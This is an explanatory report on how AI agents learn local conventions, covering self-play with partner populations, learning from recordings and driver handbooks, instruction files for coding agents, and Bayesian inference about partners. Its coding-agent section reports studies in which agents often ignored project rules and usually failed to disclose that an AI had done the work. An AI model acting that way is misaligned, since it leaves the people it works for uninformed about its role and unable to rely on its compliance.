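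To get that variety, Zhang and colleagues trained six partners across many generated environments, saved copies of each from early and midway through training, and trained the final agent with all of them. They also had the agent predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In a study with 73 people and two standard Overcooked kitchens, this agent scored higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the cross-environment agent. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. Its internal state roughly tracked how skilled a partner was, but Zhang and colleagues found little sign that it captured a particular partner's intentions.

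More varied training partners do not always produce a better agent, at least as researchers usually measure variety. Averaged over five kitchens, CoMeDi's partners differed more in their choice of actions than Zhang and colleagues' partners did, yet the CoMeDi agent did worse with people. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally varied Overcooked population they could, and the resulting agent coordinated worse with new partners. They argue that training with a population is useful if it teaches the agent to infer what its partner is doing. Adding many partners who differ in irrelevant ways may not teach the agent to do this.

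### ConventionPlay and partners who can switch

Methods that train an agent with a population of partners freeze those partners, most of which follow a single convention. The agent therefore learns to follow its partner's convention, even when that convention is poor and the partner would switch to a better one. ConventionPlay trains an agent to find out whether its partner can switch. Sriraman and colleagues compare the agent to a new chef, who can fit in with how a kitchen already works or suggest a better division of jobs and see whether the others can manage it.

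Training starts with 30 or 40 self-play policies. Pairing each with every other gives the cross-play matrix X, where X_ij is the average score of policies i and j together. Policies that follow the same convention should have similar rows. Suppose two corridor policies keep left and two keep right. Both keep-left rows are 1, 1, 0, 0 and both keep-right rows are 0, 0, 1, 1. Clustering the rows would find the two conventions without labels for left and right.

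The other way to find the groups is to factorise the matrix:

X ≈ Z W Zᵀ

Each row of Z records how strongly one policy belongs to each convention. W is a diagonal matrix with the score two policies earn when both follow a given convention. In the corridor, a keep-left policy has the row (1, 0), a keep-right policy has (0, 1), and both diagonal entries of W are 1. The product is 1 for two policies that keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, which is X. Training adjusts Z and W until the product is as close to X as possible.

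The factorisation assumes that any two policies in the same convention work well together. This assumption fails if a convention gives people different roles and nothing in the task determines who takes which role. Two cooks who both always chop may belong to the same convention, but they never serve any soup. Both approaches also require the designers to supply the number of conventions, which Sriraman and colleagues set from their knowledge of each task.

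Once the policies are grouped by convention, training can give each convention equal weight by picking a convention at random and then a policy within it. A convention that self-play rarely finds then appears in training as often as a common one. In a test game with four conventions, this improved the agent's score by up to 40%. However, the test partners were also divided equally among the four, so the test matched by design the method's assumption that all conventions are equally likely. A developer who knew that nine in ten hospitals keep left would do better to weight the conventions accordingly.

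The next set of partners can switch conventions. Each is a best response to policies from at least two of the conventions, but not all, so it can adapt within a limited range. The final agent trains with these partners and the original fixed ones.

An invented example shows why training with varied partners teaches an agent to probe, meaning to try a different convention and see whether the partner follows. Suppose two players meet for 20 rounds. Matching on A earns 1 point per round, matching on B earns 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. Every partner starts with A, but some will switch to B after seeing it three times. An agent that always plays A gets 20 points. An agent that plays B for three rounds, then returns to A if the partner has not switched, gets 17 points with a fixed partner and 34 with a flexible one. If a fraction p of partners are flexible, probing averages 17 + 17p points,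 which is more than 20 when p is above about 0.18. Probing therefore scores higher on average even if only one partner in five can switch. If A and B were worth the same, probing would only waste three rounds.

Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. In a matching game, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In a meeting game, they move around a plane and try to reach the same one of six landmarks. In a factory task, they build an object in one of five ways, such as welding or riveting, and save time if one player prepares the next tool while the other works. Each task had a version where all conventions were worth the same, one where some were worth more than others, and one where no two were worth the same.

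The rival methods included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, MEP and another method that seeks incompatible partners. They also included SyKLRBR, which trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below. The table gives scores as a percentage of the task's maximum score, for the version where every convention had a different value. Many partners could not reach that maximum with anyone, so even perfect play would score below 100%.

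| Task | Partners | Best rival | ConventionPlay, clustering | ConventionPlay, factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Matching | Trained to switch | 48.1 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Matching | Hand-written, can switch | 15.9 | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| Meeting | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 | 57.9 |
| Meeting | Trained to switch | 53.7 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Meeting | Hand-written, can switch | 27.9 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
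| Factory | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 | 31.1 |
| Factory | Trained to switch | 14.5 | 53.7 | 32.4 |
| Factory | Hand-written, can switch | 24.8 | 58.6 | 50.9 |

ConventionPlay did better than every rival with partners who could switch conventions, and by the widest margin in the factory task. The other agents often got stuck there because each player waited for the other to choose a route, whereas an agent that is ready to lead chooses one itself.

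ConventionPlay's probing brings no benefit with fixed partners. When a partner stuck to the least valuable action in the matching game, most other methods matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the resulting loss at up to 5%. The clustering results in the table fit that figure, but the factorisation version lost 13 points in the factory task, so the size of the loss depends on the grouping method.

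No people took part in these tests, and probing might work less well with them. An agent that keeps trying a different convention might confuse people, or they might take longer to notice what it is suggesting. In the hospital example, probing would have no benefit because left and right are equally good, and each attempt on the wrong side could cause a clash.

### When the local convention is missing

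Training with a population relies on the local convention resembling something in that population. In the two-soup kitchen, for example, CoMeDi's population contained no tomato strategy, because an onion cook and a tomato cook together can leave the kitchen in a state from which neither can recover, and CoMeDi tends to reject such pairs. The agent scored 27.1 with people, who might make either soup. GAMMA could not supply the missing strategy from the same data, a problem Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out", and raised the score only to 34.7.

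A partner can also do familiar jobs in an unfamiliar combination. *PopGen* (2026) paired Overcooked agents with a partner who plates and serves soup but never fetches onions, which leaves that job to the agent. A self-play agent fetched none because it had also learned to do the plating, and agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or MEP also did little when their partner did the plating. The paper's own agent put about five onions in the pot per game, so the task was not especially hard.

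Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose staff keep left on the wards but right in the basement, and a robot has trained only with people who each always keep to the same side. It has learned to copy the side the last person took. If it moves between the wards and the basement after every meeting, it will choose the wrong side at every meeting after the first. Its training would give it no way to recognize that the pattern is new, because a best response always specifies an action but need not include a signal that a partner is unlike those in training.

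The published evaluations don't test this thoroughly. ConventionPlay's test partners acted in some unfamiliar ways but followed conventions the designers already knew. The human studies used people recruited online, who varied in skill and habits but had no history together. These studies show that an agent can adapt to individuals it has never met, but not that it can pick up a practice that one group has developed over twenty years.

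The method therefore suits conventions that a designer can list or that simulation is likely to produce. Conventions about left and right are easy to include, but hand signals on a building site are much harder, because almost any gesture could mean almost anything and nothing in self-play favours the ones a particular crew uses. Data from people can supply some of the missing conventions. In the two-soup kitchen, an agent trained with a model of recorded human games scored 85.3, about three times the CoMeDi agent's score.

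## Learning the convention from records and written instructions

Before an agent acts in a place, it can often study recordings of what people there do, or rules they have written down. Recordings are most useful when the agent can already do the task and only needs to learn which convention to follow. For example, a robot that has practised passing people on either side of a corridor in simulation may need only one recording of two staff passing each other to learn which side to use.

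### Choosing a convention from a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned this idea into a training method, observationally augmented self-play. The agent receives a small set of observations from the group it will join, each consisting of a situation and the action someone took in it. It then trains in simulation with other learning agents, as in ordinary self-play, but training maximises

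J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

J is the average total reward of agent i when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The sum runs over the observed situations s and actions a for that agent's position in the group, and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to the observed action. This second term, weighted by λ, is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy the actions in recorded examples.

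Self-play alone produces a competent policy but may settle on the wrong convention. An agent that only clones a handful of observations learns the right action only in the situations it observed. Combining the two methods works because the group is assumed to be in equilibrium already, and most possible policies are not part of any equilibrium. Suppose a robot can distinguish 100 corridor situations, by width, speed and so on, and can go left or right in each. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and if it only copied, it would need an observation of every situation. If self-play only ever ends in "always left" or "always right", one observation is enough to choose between them.

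Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler procedure than the one they tested. Two players start with arbitrary policies and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. The observations are used only at the start, to overwrite the starting policies in the situations they cover. The theorem applies if this process always converges, and if moving one player's policy closer to a convention never moves the other's best response away from it. Under these conditions, every starting point that would have led to the group's convention without observations still leads there with them. For at least one possible observation, some starting points that would have led elsewhere now lead there too. The corridor meets the second condition, because the more often my partner keeps left, the more often I should. A task might not meet it if a partner who half-adopts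 a convention is harder to work with than one who ignores it.

In theory, the observations should be used only at the start of training, because forcing an agent to keep following them can create a new equilibrium. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that made the same choice. They can all settle on A or all settle on B. If the designer forces one of them to choose A permanently, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. To avoid this, λ should shrink to zero during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich left it at 1 in their experiments and saw no sign of this problem.

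### Traffic, codes and a stag hunt

In their traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach goals, earning 1 point per goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. The experimenters trained a new agent with observations from a self-play group that had settled on one side of the road, and put it among nine of that group's members. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten positions, were enough for it to adopt the group's side of the road and score nearly as well as agents that had trained together. An agent that only cloned the same 20 observations could not drive well.

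The language game has many more conventions. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. Since each landmark needs its own symbol, there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. A new speaker could learn the group's code by cloning alone, because it only has to copy three pairings. A new listener also has to learn to move, and cloning alone did very badly with fewer than 1,024 observations. Adding self-play gave high scores with relatively few observations. Cloning alone may therefore be enough when the whole convention fits in a short list, as a set of hand signals might.

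In the stag hunt, two players can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Chasing the stag earns nothing unless the partner does it too, so agents early in training learn to collect plants. No run of ordinary self-play produced joint hunting, and the experimenters had to change the rewards to create partners that hunted. An agent given a moderate number of observations of those partners often learned to hunt under the original rewards, and outscored pairs that had trained together without observations. This is the most useful of the three results for an agent entering an established group, because a population built by self-play would have contained no hunters to practise with.

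All the partners in these experiments were programs that had settled on one convention, so the observations were unusually clean. Complete observations can also be hard to get. A roadside camera records that cars stay on the left, but not everything their drivers were reacting to. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) also uses recordings of the group's actions that leave out the situations in which they were taken. A second network, the adversary, learns to tell these actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward when the adversary mistakes its actions for the group's. To succeed, the agent has to use each action about as often as the group does.

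That narrows the options considerably. With ten equally common situations and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If the group takes the same action in nine of the ten situations, only 10 policies have the right proportions, and even if it takes each action in five, only 252 do. The agent can't tell from the proportions which action belongs to which situation, so it still needs some complete observations. In each of three simulated tasks, for at least one number of complete observations, Tucker and colleagues' method did as well as its rivals did with twice as many. They warn that if the extra recordings are unrepresentative, the adversary will push the agent towards the wrong convention.

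### Moving a driving model to another country

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with recordings of real drivers. Their model divides driving into an "archetype", which is meant to be common to drivers everywhere, and a "culture", which varies from place to place. It scores each possible action a in situation s as

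Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a)ᵀ w

The archetype Ψ is a neural network that describes the situation and action in 12 numbers. The culture w is a list of 12 weights, one for each number. Lu and colleagues first trained Ψ on motorway recordings from Germany, with every weight set to 1. They then froze Ψ and refitted only the weights. Because there are only 12 weights, this needed just 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one.

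One of their measures was time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. The table shows the root-mean-square error between each model's times and those of the recorded drivers. The local models had no German training.

| Model | Local data used | Error, China | Error, USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
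| German model, weights refitted | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (USA) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local model | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Local model | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The top row shows the error from learning from the wrong group, and refitting the weights removed most of it. Lane changes followed a similar pattern. The refitted model changed lanes in 32% of Chinese trajectories, close to the recorded figure, while a local model with 5% of the data changed lanes in 53%. The comparison with local models doesn't isolate the benefit of the German data, because those models used a different kind of network. For acceleration in the American data, however, the refitted model's error was slightly larger than the unchanged model's.

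It is also doubtful how much the weights reflect culture. All the recordings come from motorways, but the middle third of drivers, ranked by speed and acceleration, averaged only about 24 kilometres per hour in the Chinese data and 28 in the American data, while most German speeds were between 54 and 162. The Chinese recordings come from a dataset associated with research on traffic jams. A model refitted on them may have learned how people drive in a queue, which could be much the same in Germany. Comparing recordings from China and Germany at the same traffic density would separate the effects of culture and congestion. The tests also replayed recorded traffic, so other drivers could not react to the model's choices.

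### Reading the driver's handbook

Written rules can help an agent that has no local recordings. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, an early system that adapts a driving plan to the local driver's handbook. Its inputs are the plan, a description of the scene, the handbook and a note of anything unexpected. The language model GPT-4 chooses one or two keywords, and a text search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then revises the plan using those paragraphs. In one example, the plan is for a car from California to turn right at a red light in New York City, and another driver honks. LLaDA finds the rule against turning right on red and changes the plan.

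Li and colleagues tested it with a planner trained on driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and moved to Boston, where it keeps right. The planner improved only slightly. The average distance between its path and the human driver's fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. One likely reason is that each plan covered only three seconds, and few handbook rules change where a car should be three seconds from now. People were more positive about the advice itself. Twenty-four participants judged eight cases, and in about 70% of their answers they said the instructions strictly followed the local law.

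LLaDA was too slow to run inside a car's control loop, and it depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. It could also learn only what the handbook contained. Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal pattern that goes beyond the regulations and sometimes against them, so a car that learns only from the handbook would miss it. A car that learns only from recordings could miss a rule that matters in situations too rare to have been recorded.

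Agents that read local rules before acting are now common in software development, where researchers can check far more of the agents' work against those rules.

### Instruction files for coding agents

People who work on the same software have to agree on many things that could as easily be done another way, such as the wording of a commit message, the note saved with each set of changes. Django and Flask are both tools for building websites, but Django requires an issue number in the message and Flask prohibits one. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 mandatory rules from 12 projects and found that only 12 closely resembled a rule in another project. A coding agent, meaning a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, could hardly guess such rules from a general knowledge of programming.

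Many projects keep an instruction file for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of a session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of repositories from 22,854 projects, the median set of instructions has 818 words, and 98.2% of sets contain at least one rule. About half of the sets have a rule about checking the work before declaring it finished.

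Studies of whether these files help agents complete tasks have mostly found no clear benefit. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects. Developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and files written by a language model lowered it by 2, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The model-written files also raised costs by more than 20%, because agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

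Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with two agents. Claude Code passed 53.3% of attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. The study had only 17 tasks, though, and Khatri calculated that it had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

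This is weak evidence about conventions, because the tests in these studies check only whether the code works, and a commit message in the wrong form passes all of them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added an option to Jinja, a tool for producing web pages from templates. The code passed all 171 checks, but the agent left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. To learn whether an agent has picked up a project's conventions, researchers have to check each rule separately.

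Instructions that state technical facts can save time without affecting conventions. One project in Khatri's study had a warning that its full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning always in view, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67.

### Whether agents obey

Some instructions have an immediate effect. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Compliance with a project's full set of rules is much lower.

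Dang and colleagues had agents complete 500 tasks, including the commit messages and the written request to accept the change, and ran a small program to check each rule. When the agents were told where to find the project's rules and to read them first, they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. In 71% of these runs the agent never tried to fetch the documents, and in only about one run in eight did it obtain any of the text. When all the rules were in a single local file, most agents opened it, and compliance was about nine percentage points higher. The table gives average compliance for the four models with OpenHands, one of two programs that let the models act on files.

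| Kind of rule | Agent had to fetch the rules | Rules in one local file |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and version control | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Change requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Disclosing the use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The gain was largest for commit messages, where practices are often arbitrary and agents most need instructions. It was small for programming style, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the usual style from their training data. The agents usually failed to disclose that an AI had done the work even though they had been given the rule, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for that low figure. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, so current agents may do better.

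Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead of set tasks. They took instructions from files in 268 repositories and wrote programs to check whether changes that agents had made while the instructions were in place complied with them. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could check, but agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%. They followed instructions about how to write code more often than instructions about testing.

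This division comes partly from small samples. The median instruction applied to only three changes, and an instruction that applied to a single change could only score 0% or 100%. But 86% of instructions with at least five relevant changes were still at one extreme or the other. Errors in the checking programs are a more serious concern. Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of these programs and found that about three in ten did not implement their instruction correctly, often because they accepted only an example given in the file. That would make an instruction look ignored when the agent had followed it. Other programs passed changes that had nothing to do with the instruction, which would make compliance look too high.

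Even so, an agent that follows a few instructions may not follow the rest, so a team would have to check each one that matters. For rules about commit messages and similar matters, Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest using a program that rejects changes in the wrong form, so that the rule is enforced even if the agent overlooks it.

### When records and rules mislead

The advantage of observationally augmented self-play is that an agent needs only a few observations to choose between conventions, but it can choose wrongly if those few are misleading. Suppose hospital staff follow their convention in 80% of passages and a robot adopts whichever side most of its recordings show. The robot chooses the wrong side 20% of the time with one recording and about 6% of the time with five. More recordings reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if they all come from another hospital, or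 from this one before the staff changed sides. In those cases, a larger collection may only make the robot's designers more confident.

Dates are easy to overlook even in careful work. Dang and colleagues took their rules from each project's latest documentation but their tasks from older issues, so an agent that copied the surrounding code might have followed the practice of the time and lost marks for it. The reverse probably happens in ordinary use, when a project changes its habits and nobody updates the instruction file.

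A written rule may also never have matched what people do. The study by Voria and colleagues covered only changes made by agents, so it can't show whether human contributors followed the instructions that agents never followed. If they didn't, some of those instructions may be like the "keep left" sign in a building where everyone keeps right. An agent that has both the rule and a record of practice can at least notice the conflict, but that doesn't settle which one it should follow, particularly if the local habit is unsafe.

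Records of practice have the opposite weakness, because many things that people regularly do are not conventions. RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, infers a project's unwritten practices from its code and tries to avoid mistaking a common pattern for a convention. In Jinja, it found that several functions that reduce a list to a single value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. It proposed this as a general rule, then searched the code for counterexamples. For an empty list, the function that adds up items returns its starting value, normally zero, and the one that joins pieces of text returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from the list.

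RepoNorm also avoids counting the same evidence twice. Two of the supporting functions share a piece of code, so it counts their agreement as one case. The same caution would apply to recordings of a corridor in which one porter appears 50 times. When the current code doesn't answer a question, RepoNorm checks the record of past changes.

He and colleagues tested the resulting guidance with three models on 121 tasks. When agents had the guidance, compliance with requirements such as updating the list of changes was 32% to 45% higher than without it, and overall compliance was 7% to 11% higher. In a sample of the practices RepoNorm identified, 86% were correct.

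Searching for counterexamples shows how far a regularity extends, but not why people keep to it. If every driver in a set of recordings slows down at the same bend, the reason could be a convention, a speed camera or a poor road surface. It is a convention only if drivers would switch if everyone else did, and recordings in which nobody switches can't show that. Self-play offers some protection because it simulates what happens when others behave differently. If λ shrinks to zero as the theory recommends, an agent should drop a copied habit that lowers its reward in the simulation, though it may keep one that doesn't. A driving model that only imitates recordings has no such check, so it will copy the slowing down whatever the reason.

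## Inferring the convention from partners' behaviour

An agent can learn the current convention as it works from the people it meets, whereas recordings may come from the wrong hospital or the wrong year. It usually keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each convention its partners may be following, and revises it after every encounter.

### Bayes' rule in a corridor

The basic procedure has four steps.

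1. List the candidate conventions and give each one a starting probability.
2. Work out how likely each of the partner's possible actions would be under each convention.
3. When the partner acts, multiply each convention's probability by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Choose an action that does well given the new probabilities, and go back to step 2.

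Step 3 is Bayes' rule. After t observations, the probability of convention c is

P(c | a₁, …, aₜ) = P(c) ∏ₖ P(aₖ | sₖ, c) / Σ_c′ P(c′) ∏ₖ P(aₖ | sₖ, c′)

Here P(c) is the starting probability, and P(aₖ | sₖ, c) is the probability that a person following c would take action aₖ in situation sₖ. The sum runs over all the conventions on the list.

The hospital robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side, and staff follow their convention 80% of the time. If the first person passes on the left, the robot multiplies each convention's probability by the chance of a left pass under that convention, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for right. Dividing by the sum of 0.50 gives the left convention a probability of 0.80. If a second person also passes on the left, the products are 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or about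 0.94.

Each passage on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left convention by four, and each passage on the right divides them by four. Three passages on the left and one on the right give the same odds as two on the left. The factor of four comes from the 80% figure, which the designers have to estimate. If staff followed their convention only 60% of the time, two passages on the left would give the left convention a probability of 0.69.

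### Observations that count for less

This calculation assumes that every exception has a momentary cause, such as a trolley in the way, so two passages by the same porter count as much as one each by two porters. But some people have habits of their own. Suppose that 90% of staff habitually take the local side and 10% the other side, and that everyone takes their habitual side 87.5% of the time. The local side still accounts for 80% of passages, so one passage on the left gives a probability of 0.80 that left is the local side. Two passages on the left by different people raise it to 0.94, but two by the same person raise it only to 0.88. Further passages by that person can never raise it above 0.90, because that person may be one of the 10%.

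A partner who adapts to the robot may provide no evidence of the local convention. Suppose the robot moves to the left early, and staff do the same whatever their own convention. Passing on the left is then equally likely under both conventions, so it should not change the odds. The formula gives this result if the situation sₖ includes the robot's own move. If sₖ leaves that move out, the robot will be 98% sure of the left convention after three such encounters, despite having no evidence for it. The robot can avoid the problem by waiting for the other person to choose, or by watching staff pass each other. Watching two staff pass gives one observation, not two, because each person is responding to the other.

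### Type-based methods

Ad hoc teamwork researchers call this approach type-based. A type is a hypothesis about how a teammate behaves that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. "Keeps left 80% of the time" is a simple type, while others may describe teammates that learn or respond to the agent. According to Mirsky and colleagues, designers write types by hand, learn them from data or generate them by reinforcement learning, and most methods choose among them by Bayesian updating.

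Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, combined this kind of belief with planning. They called the result Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, after John Harsanyi's work on games between players of unknown type and Richard Bellman's method of planning ahead. Leaving out chance events in the surroundings, the value of taking action a after history H is

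V(a | H) = Σ_c P(c | H) Σ_b P(b | H, c) [ r(a, b) + γ max_a′ V(a′ | H′) ]

Here b ranges over the partner's possible actions, r is the immediate reward, and H′ is the history with the two new actions added. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version that also updates the agent's belief about its partner's type within each imagined future. This agent can consider the benefit of revealing the partner's type when it plans its actions, whereas ConventionPlay's agent has to learn through training when to probe. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

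Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a game where three players collect food from a grid. Each player and each item has a level, and neighbouring players can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's. HBA had four hand-written types, such as "go to the nearest food". None exactly matched the real teammates, because these had limited sight or learned as they played, and some switched behaviour at random. HBA still cleared the grid in 83% of games, against 73% to 75% for three learning methods without such a list. In the games it finished, it earned more than twice as much per step as those methods. Six people who played the same games cleared the grid every time.

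They also ran an experiment with 427 visitors to the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a program that learned how often the visitor took each action. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the other program. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, more than 28% of matches with HBA had mutual cooperation in at least half of the last ten rounds, compared with none of the matches with the other program. Average payoffs were the same for both programs in both games.

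The experiment mainly suggests that a short list of types can help an agent recognise a person's pattern from a few actions, since the games were not coordination games in this report's sense. People seemed to change their pattern every two or three rounds in rock-paper-scissors, though that estimate comes from the probabilities HBA itself assigned to their types.

PLASTIC-Policy, another type-based method, uses stored recordings of earlier teams. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the agent searches each team's recordings for the moment most like the one it was just in, then compares what happened next in the recording with what it has just observed. The closer the match, the more likely the agent considers that team. It then uses a policy prepared for the team it considers most likely. This avoids planning from scratch, which can be impractical in large or continuous settings such as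 robot football. The method is less suitable when familiar individuals form a new team, because it recognises whole teams.

When a convention is local, it helps to recognise the whole group rather than judge each member separately. HBA in its usual form keeps a separate belief about each teammate, so a robot using it would start from even odds with every new porter, however many it had already met. An agent with separate beliefs can also miss how people's actions are related. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which two people never take the same action. An agent that tracks them separately, using a form of the update that allows for changing types, ends up giving each of the four combinations a probability of a quarter, though two of them never occur. A joint belief corrects this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of people. In the hospital it is simpler to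 make the convention the hypothesis, as in the corridor calculation, and treat personal habits as variation around it.

### What the guarantees cover

Albrecht and colleagues extended work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to give a guarantee for HBA. If the partner's true type is on the list, has a starting probability above zero and never changes, the agent's predictions of what will happen eventually become arbitrarily accurate. A type can itself be a way of learning, so the guarantee can cover a partner who adapts to the agent, provided the list includes that particular way of adapting.

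An agent can predict its partner's behaviour correctly without knowing the partner's type. In one example, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent betrays it, the partner turns hostile for good with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An agent that never betrays its partner learns nothing about which type it has. If it betrays the partner to find out, it may make the partner permanently hostile and still not be certain of the type.

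Two conventions can also prescribe the same behaviour in all but rare situations. Suppose hospital staff always keep left, but the robot does not know whether in an emergency they all stand against the nearest wall or all clear the left side for the bed. Ordinary encounters are equally likely under both conventions, so seeing a thousand of them would not change the odds between the two. The robot would predict almost every encounter correctly and still not know where to go when an emergency bed came through. Lewis's telephone precedent is ambiguous in the same way. Designers can at least look for situations in which the remaining candidates prescribe different actions, and ask staff about those.

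The guarantee also fails if the partner's type changes. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who switches at random between a type that always chooses A and a type that always chooses B. Each type gives zero probability to one of the actions, so once the agent has seen both, the formula rules out both types and can't produce a belief. In the hospital, no passage has zero probability, but an established belief changes slowly. If staff switch sides after the robot has seen 20 passages on the left, the robot must see 20 on the right just to return to even odds.

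Alternatively, an agent can add up the probabilities each type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a version that also gave recent actions more weight. In a foraging test where the teammate changed type every 10 to 20 steps, an agent using this version did as well as one that was always told the correct type.

But adding can leave the agent permanently unsure. If the hospital's convention is to keep left, the left convention gains an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per passage and the right convention gains 0.32. The robot's belief in the left convention settles around 0.68 even after thousands of passages, whereas multiplying would bring it close to 1. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding without recency weights gives the right answer if the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random, but neither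 condition holds in this hospital.

An agent's starting probabilities can have lasting effects when its partners adapt. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting these probabilities in 78 simple two-player games. HBA often identified the partner's type within three to five rounds, but the starting probabilities could still make a significant difference to its long-term payoff because its early actions had already influenced how the partner behaved. A robot that starts with a slight preference for the left might similarly teach its regular colleagues to pass it on the left, and then take their behaviour as confirmation.

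### When the true convention is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the candidate conventions with one another, so a robot can become almost certain of one that does not exist. Suppose people in a hospital pass on either side at random, but the robot considers only "left" and "right" conventions. It sees 100 passages, 55 of them on the left. With ten more passages on the left than on the right, the odds in favour of "left" are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A left convention should have produced about 80 passages on the left, but "right" fits the observations even worse.

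An agent may never correct a wrong model of its partner. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent has to choose the same action as a partner who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates starting with right, so it chooses the wrong side every time but keeps expecting to succeed on the next attempt. But wrong models are sometimes harmless. If the agent instead has two other incorrect hypotheses, it matches its partner on the second move because both predict that move correctly.

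One remedy is to add more general candidates. Adding "no convention, either side equally likely" to the robot's list would settle the 55-to-45 case, because the observations are nearly five million times more likely under it than under "left". Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a candidate that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. This candidate will gradually gain probability if all the others are wrong.

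They also developed a statistical test that can show a model to be wrong without having a better one to replace it.

1. The agent records what the partner did in each situation.
2. It uses the model to generate many alternative sets of actions for the same situations.
3. It scores how well the real actions and the generated ones fit the model.
4. It calculates how unusual the real score would be if the model were correct, and rejects the model if the answer falls below a chosen threshold.

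One of their scores divides the probability the model gave to the observed action by the probability it gave to the likeliest action, and averages the result over all passages. Under the left convention, a passage on the left scores 0.8/0.8 = 1 and a passage on the right scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the convention is correct, the average should be close to 0.85, and sets of 100 generated passages would seldom average below 0.79. The 55-to-45 record averages 0.66, so the robot should reject the left convention despite the million-to-one odds in its favour. After only five passages, three of them on the left, the robot would have no reason to reject it, because a true left convention produces a score at least that low about a quarter of the time.

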